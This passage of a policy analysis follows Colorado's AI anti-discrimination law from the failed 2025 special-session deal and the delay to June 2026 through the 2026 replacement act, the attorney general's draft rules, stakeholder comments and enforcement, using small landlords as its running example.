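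Rodriguez said that business, consumer advocates, labor and educators had accepted the compromise. The Colorado Sun reported that some in the technology industry had accepted it too. The largest technology companies probably never did. On Sunday night the terms that affected them were still unsettled, and their representatives were complaining that Democrats had cut them out of the talks. Rodriguez said on Monday that the industry had turned against the deal "overnight", but it seems more likely that the negotiators had reached a deal without the largest companies and could not win them over.

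By Monday morning the deal was falling apart, mainly over liability. Rodriguez told the Senate that "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Titone said the companies were also demanding unreasonable influence over the drafting. BSA, the software trade association, said only that the proposal "fell short" and that Colorado now had a chance to write clearer, more practical rules.

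Simon gives a more specific explanation, saying that Rodriguez removed the developers' defense during the Senate debate, then tried too late to save the deal by withdrawing the liability provision altogether. Simon clearly favors the 2024 act, and The Colorado Sun's report of the collapse does not include these steps. But if the account is right, the companies' objection is easier to understand, because a vendor would have been liable for a customer's misuse even after forbidding it and doing everything reasonable to prevent it.

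Rodriguez complained that the industry "would rather return to" the 2024 act, which it had spent more than a year attacking. That was a sensible choice for a large vendor. The 2024 act had no joint liability, only the attorney general could enforce it, and a delay would give companies another session to weaken it. Simon cites an Axios Denver count showing that more than 100 companies and organizations hired about 150 lobbyists to work on Rodriguez's bill.

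### The delay to June 30, 2026

On Monday afternoon Rodriguez replaced the contents of SB25B-004 with a delay to the 2024 act's start date. The final version of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moves that date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and leaves the act's duties and small-deployer exemption unchanged.

The Senate passed the bill 29 to 3. The House first voted for a start date of October 1, 2026, then accepted June 30, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025). It passed the bill 48 to 14 on August 26. All but two of the House members who voted no were Democrats, The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. Titone opposed the bill and had taken her name off it the night before because she would not support "kicking the can down the road". Polis signed it on August 28.

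Business groups welcomed the result. Loren Furman of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce thanked Rodriguez for not pushing "bad policy through a rushed special session process". Simon argues that the industry had won very little, since the act it would face in June was identical to the one it would have faced in February. The text was the same, but the delay mattered more than Simon allows because it gave lawmakers a full regular session, from January to May 2026, to rewrite the act before anyone had to comply with it.

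No law passed in 2025 moved any duty from small deployers to developers. After the session, Polis convened technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts in the Colorado AI Policy Work Group to negotiate a replacement for the act before the new deadline, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

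## The 2026 act and what small businesses now owe

The work group that Polis convened after the 2025 delay reached an agreement where the legislature's task force had failed, mainly by dropping the disputed duties. Its proposal, the KILO draft, replaced most internal compliance work with notices, explanations, human review and record-keeping, according to Boudjalis in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. Several of its terms became law, including the requirement to keep records for three years and the combined notice for credit decisions described in Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*.

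In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to challenge the 2024 act, which was due to start on June 30. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the case was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The suspension may have mattered because the 2026 act, read literally, repeals the old one only from January 1, 2027, which would leave the 2024 act's duties on the books for the six months after June 30.

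Rodriguez sponsored the replacement with Senate President James Coleman and Representatives Duran and Bacon. The other sponsors included Titone, who had opposed the 2025 delay, and Amabile, Frizell, Lindstedt and Carter, who had led the rival bill in August 2025. Baisley, who had tried to repeal the 2024 act outright, also sponsored it. Polis signed it on May 14.

### Duties under the two acts

The table shows which act imposes each duty. The column for smaller deployers assumes that they met the 2024 act's other conditions for exemption.

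| Duty | Developers | Deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Larger deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care against discrimination | 2024 only | 2024 only | 2024 only |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | 2024 only | 2024 only | 2024 only |
| Run a risk management program | Neither | Neither | 2024 only |
| Complete impact assessments and yearly reviews | Neither | Neither | 2024 only |
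| Publish a statement about the systems | 2024 only | Neither | 2024 only |
| Make the vendor's impact assessment available | Neither | 2024 only | Neither |
| Give deployers documentation | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Notify deployers of significant updates | 2026 only | Neither | Neither |
| Notify people before a decision | Neither | Both | Both |
| Explain an adverse decision | Neither | Both | Both (within 30 days under the 2026 act) |
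| Let people correct wrong data | Neither | Both | Both |
| Offer human review | Neither | Both (2026: where commercially reasonable) | Both (2026: where commercially reasonable) |
| Keep compliance records for three years | 2026 only | 2026 only | Both, but the 2024 act covered only impact assessments |

The 30-day deadline applies to smaller deployers too, because the 2026 act dropped the 50-employee threshold and has no other exemption based on size. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, contrasts this with California, whose rules on automated decisions also start on January 1, 2027. Those rules cover only businesses that meet at least one of three thresholds: about $28 million in annual revenue, handling the personal information of 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earning more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A 30-person landlord could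 easily fall below all three and have no duties under the California rules.

Colorado's exemptions depend on the type of business. A doctor's office is largely exempt, except for decisions about its own staff and a few disclosures to patients. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms count as complying, except in employment decisions. The 2024 act counted decisions about legal services as consequential, but the 2026 act does not, so a small law firm can use AI to choose its clients without sending anyone a notice.

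Developers must still tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on, its known limits and risks, and how to use and monitor it. They no longer have to hand over the results of bias evaluations. Since they must disclose only "known" risks, a vendor that never tests its tool may have few to disclose. The 60-person landlord no longer has to assess the tool either, so it could use the tool on applicants without anyone having checked it for bias. Anti-discrimination law still gives both businesses a reason to check, but the 2026 act doesn't require either to.

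### The two landlords

The 30-person and 60-person landlords now have identical duties. Each can notify applicants with a prominent link or posting where people apply. After rejecting someone because of the tool's score, the landlord has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The landlord must also explain how to correct personal data, how to ask for human review, and how to find out the tool's name, version and developer and the kinds and sources of data used. The landlord must provide only those details about the tool that the vendor has supplied.

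The larger of the two landlords gained far more, because it no longer has to do the internal compliance work from which the smaller one was already exempt. A property company with 6,000 employees no longer has those duties either, and it probably saved more money because it has more systems to assess.

The smaller landlord no longer has to report discrimination to the attorney general or pass on the vendor's impact assessment, and it can refuse human review where review would be commercially unreasonable. It can also train the tool on its own eviction records, or hire 20 more people, without taking on extra duties. But it must now give explanations by a deadline and keep records for three years.

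Some small businesses will fall outside the act because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or draft material for human review. A landlord who asks a general chatbot to summarize rental applications is therefore probably exempt, but the act probably applies if the landlord asks it to rank the applicants. Even then, the chatbot's maker would not owe the landlord documentation unless it had sold or marketed the product for such decisions.

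### Who pays for discrimination

Section 6-1-1707 settles how developers and deployers share liability, the question that broke up the August 2025 deal. A person can sue the developer, the deployer or both under existing anti-discrimination law, and the court must decide each one's share of the fault. The act adds no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. In the earlier example of a $100,000 award, a landlord found 30% at fault would owe $30,000 even if the vendor had gone bankrupt.

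That protects a small deployer from paying for a flaw in a model it couldn't inspect, but leaves the tenant with the loss. It also hurts the landlord, because the tenant's lawyer can't collect the whole award from a large vendor and has to pursue the landlord for the last $30,000.

Developers are liable only for uses that they intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. Any one of these seems to be enough. A vendor that advertises its tool to landlords probably can't avoid liability by forbidding tenant screening in its contracts, as SB 25-318 might have let it do. But if a landlord uses the tool to choose maintenance staff, the landlord alone is responsible. Unlike Rodriguez's bill of August 2025, the 2026 act excuses the vendor even if it did nothing to prevent the misuse. This is bad for small businesses that use one product for several purposes.

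The act also voids contract terms that shift a party's liability for its own discrimination to the other party. This is probably the most useful of the liability rules for small deployers, because a vendor with a biased model can't use the contract to make the landlord pay for the vendor's discrimination. The landlord can't make the vendor pay for the landlord's own discrimination either, though it can still buy insurance. A vendor that has met its documentation duties can still require a customer to cover the vendor's costs if the customer uses the product in a way the vendor never offered.

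### The letter's other points

The act also delivered much of the rest of what Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez had promised. It covers fewer systems, because a system's output must now actually affect the outcome of a decision, much as BSA had asked. Businesses no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general unprompted, and they normally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general sues. People can still take discrimination complaints to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission, because the act leaves existing remedies in place. Startups got lighter duties but no exemption of their own.

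The promise about appeals was not kept. Under the letter, a rejected applicant would have appealed to the attorney general, but the act leaves human review with the deployer, here the landlord. The landlord must choose a trained reviewer who has the authority to reverse the decision, looks at the underlying evidence, and doesn't simply defer to the tool. This may be the hardest duty left for a small landlord. It is better for applicants, though, because a state office can investigate a landlord but is unlikely to get anyone an apartment in time.

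### The attorney general's rules

How hard the act will be for small businesses depends largely on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. The act's text does not make its start date conditional on finishing those rules, although Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* describes it as conditional.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which Weiser's office filed as a draft on August 11, would make a deployer's size relevant only to whether human review is commercially reasonable. Size and capacity would be among seven factors, along with cost, the availability of qualified reviewers and the harm to the consumer. The deployer would have to prove with specific evidence that a review was unreasonable.

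Landlords would get little help from this. The draft presumes that review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a "basic human need", and gives the example of a property manager who refuses to renew a lease. To rebut the presumption, the manager would have to show that review was technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result, and could not rely on the business's small size alone.

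The procedure would also be hard for an office with one leasing manager. The reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The landlord would have 45 days to finish the review and would have to put the rejection on hold until then "where possible". If that meant keeping a $2,000-a-month apartment empty for the full 45 days, the landlord would lose about $3,000 in rent.

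In another of the draft's examples, the same manager might have to audit the AI system because the reviewer suspects a malfunction. Weiser had argued in 2025 that businesses like this can't look inside a vendor's model. If the manager can't fix the system, the draft allows a fresh review of the tenant's evidence, which seems a much better use of a small landlord's time.

The act requires a description of the tool's role. The draft would also require the main reasons for the decision and any score that contributed to it. A landlord that couldn't explain how the tool had influenced the result would be breaking the law. This would help applicants and give landlords a reason to avoid vendors that won't explain their products, but it would also hold landlords responsible for a vendor's failure to explain. The draft would let landlords that already send the notices required by federal credit-reporting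 law add the missing information to those instead of sending a second notice.

Small developers that build a covered product on someone else's covered technology would have a new duty to obtain the original developer's documentation, as far as they reasonably could, and pass it on. For a firm like Eli Wood's, this is less of a burden than the liability it faced in 2025. But an original developer that offers only a general-purpose model may have no documents to give.

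In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the Colorado Attorney General promised a revised draft of the rules by September 23. It came out on October 6, less than three weeks before the October 26 public hearing. Final rules don't appear to have come out by early December, so small businesses have only weeks to prepare for requirements that may still change.

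### Objections from business and consumer groups

One of the main changes in October concerned which decisions count. The August draft had offered two tests for whether a tool "materially influences" a decision. Both presumed that it did in certain circumstances, but one presumption was easier to rebut (Byte Back, 2026). Weiser's office chose that test, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, which Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce.

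The Chamber welcomed that choice but objected to the presumption, which applies whenever the decision-maker has reviewed an output about the person and the decision is consistent with that output. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the tool. That can happen, but the reviewer can then rebut the presumption by showing an independent review of substantial information. Without a presumption, any landlord could say that the manager had ignored the score, and a rejected applicant would have no way to check.

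The Chamber has a better case on data sources. The October draft would require deployers to name each source of personal data, and would presume that they know where their vendors got it. A 30-person landlord may have no idea which court database or data broker supplied an eviction record. If third parties held data needed for a request, the landlord would also have 15 days to list them all. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records", but then an applicant with a false eviction record wouldn't know whom to ask to correct it. Requiring the vendor to supply the names would help both the landlord and the applicant, and would be closer to what the June 2024 letter promised.

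Crenshaw also asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations, and for an estimate of compliance costs. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported similar complaints about timing from technology, banking and other business groups.

Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft a positive step but warned that some provisions gave deployers loopholes. Kara Williams, EPIC's counsel, testified that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm. The test for material influence could allow this, since a deployer that documents an independent human review may owe the applicant no notice. The Chamber and EPIC were both arguing mainly about deployers, who must do most of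 the work the act still requires.

### Enforcement from January 2027

Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice, documentation and record-keeping duties. In a cover letter to the October draft, Weiser's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. The statement should reassure a small landlord that sends a notice late, but Crenshaw pointed out that it doesn't bind anyone. It is even less reliable because Weiser, like Polis, is finishing his second consecutive term, the limit in Colorado. Their elected successors take office on January 12, 2027.

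The next attorney general will have little new money to spend on enforcement. Lawmakers gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee. The xAI lawsuit may also interfere with enforcement if the suspension continues into January, but xAI filed it against the old act and would presumably have to revise its claims to challenge the new one.

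Beginning in January 2028, the attorney general must report to lawmakers each year on enforcement. The reports must count separately, for developers and deployers, the lawsuits filed, the lawsuits completed, the chances to fix violations that the attorney general offered, and the businesses that failed to use those chances. They don't have to include the size of any business, so readers could learn that most cases were against deployers but not whether those were small landlords or national chains. There may be only two reports, because the section that requires them expires on January 1, 2030, along with the 60-day period that businesses get to fix a violation.
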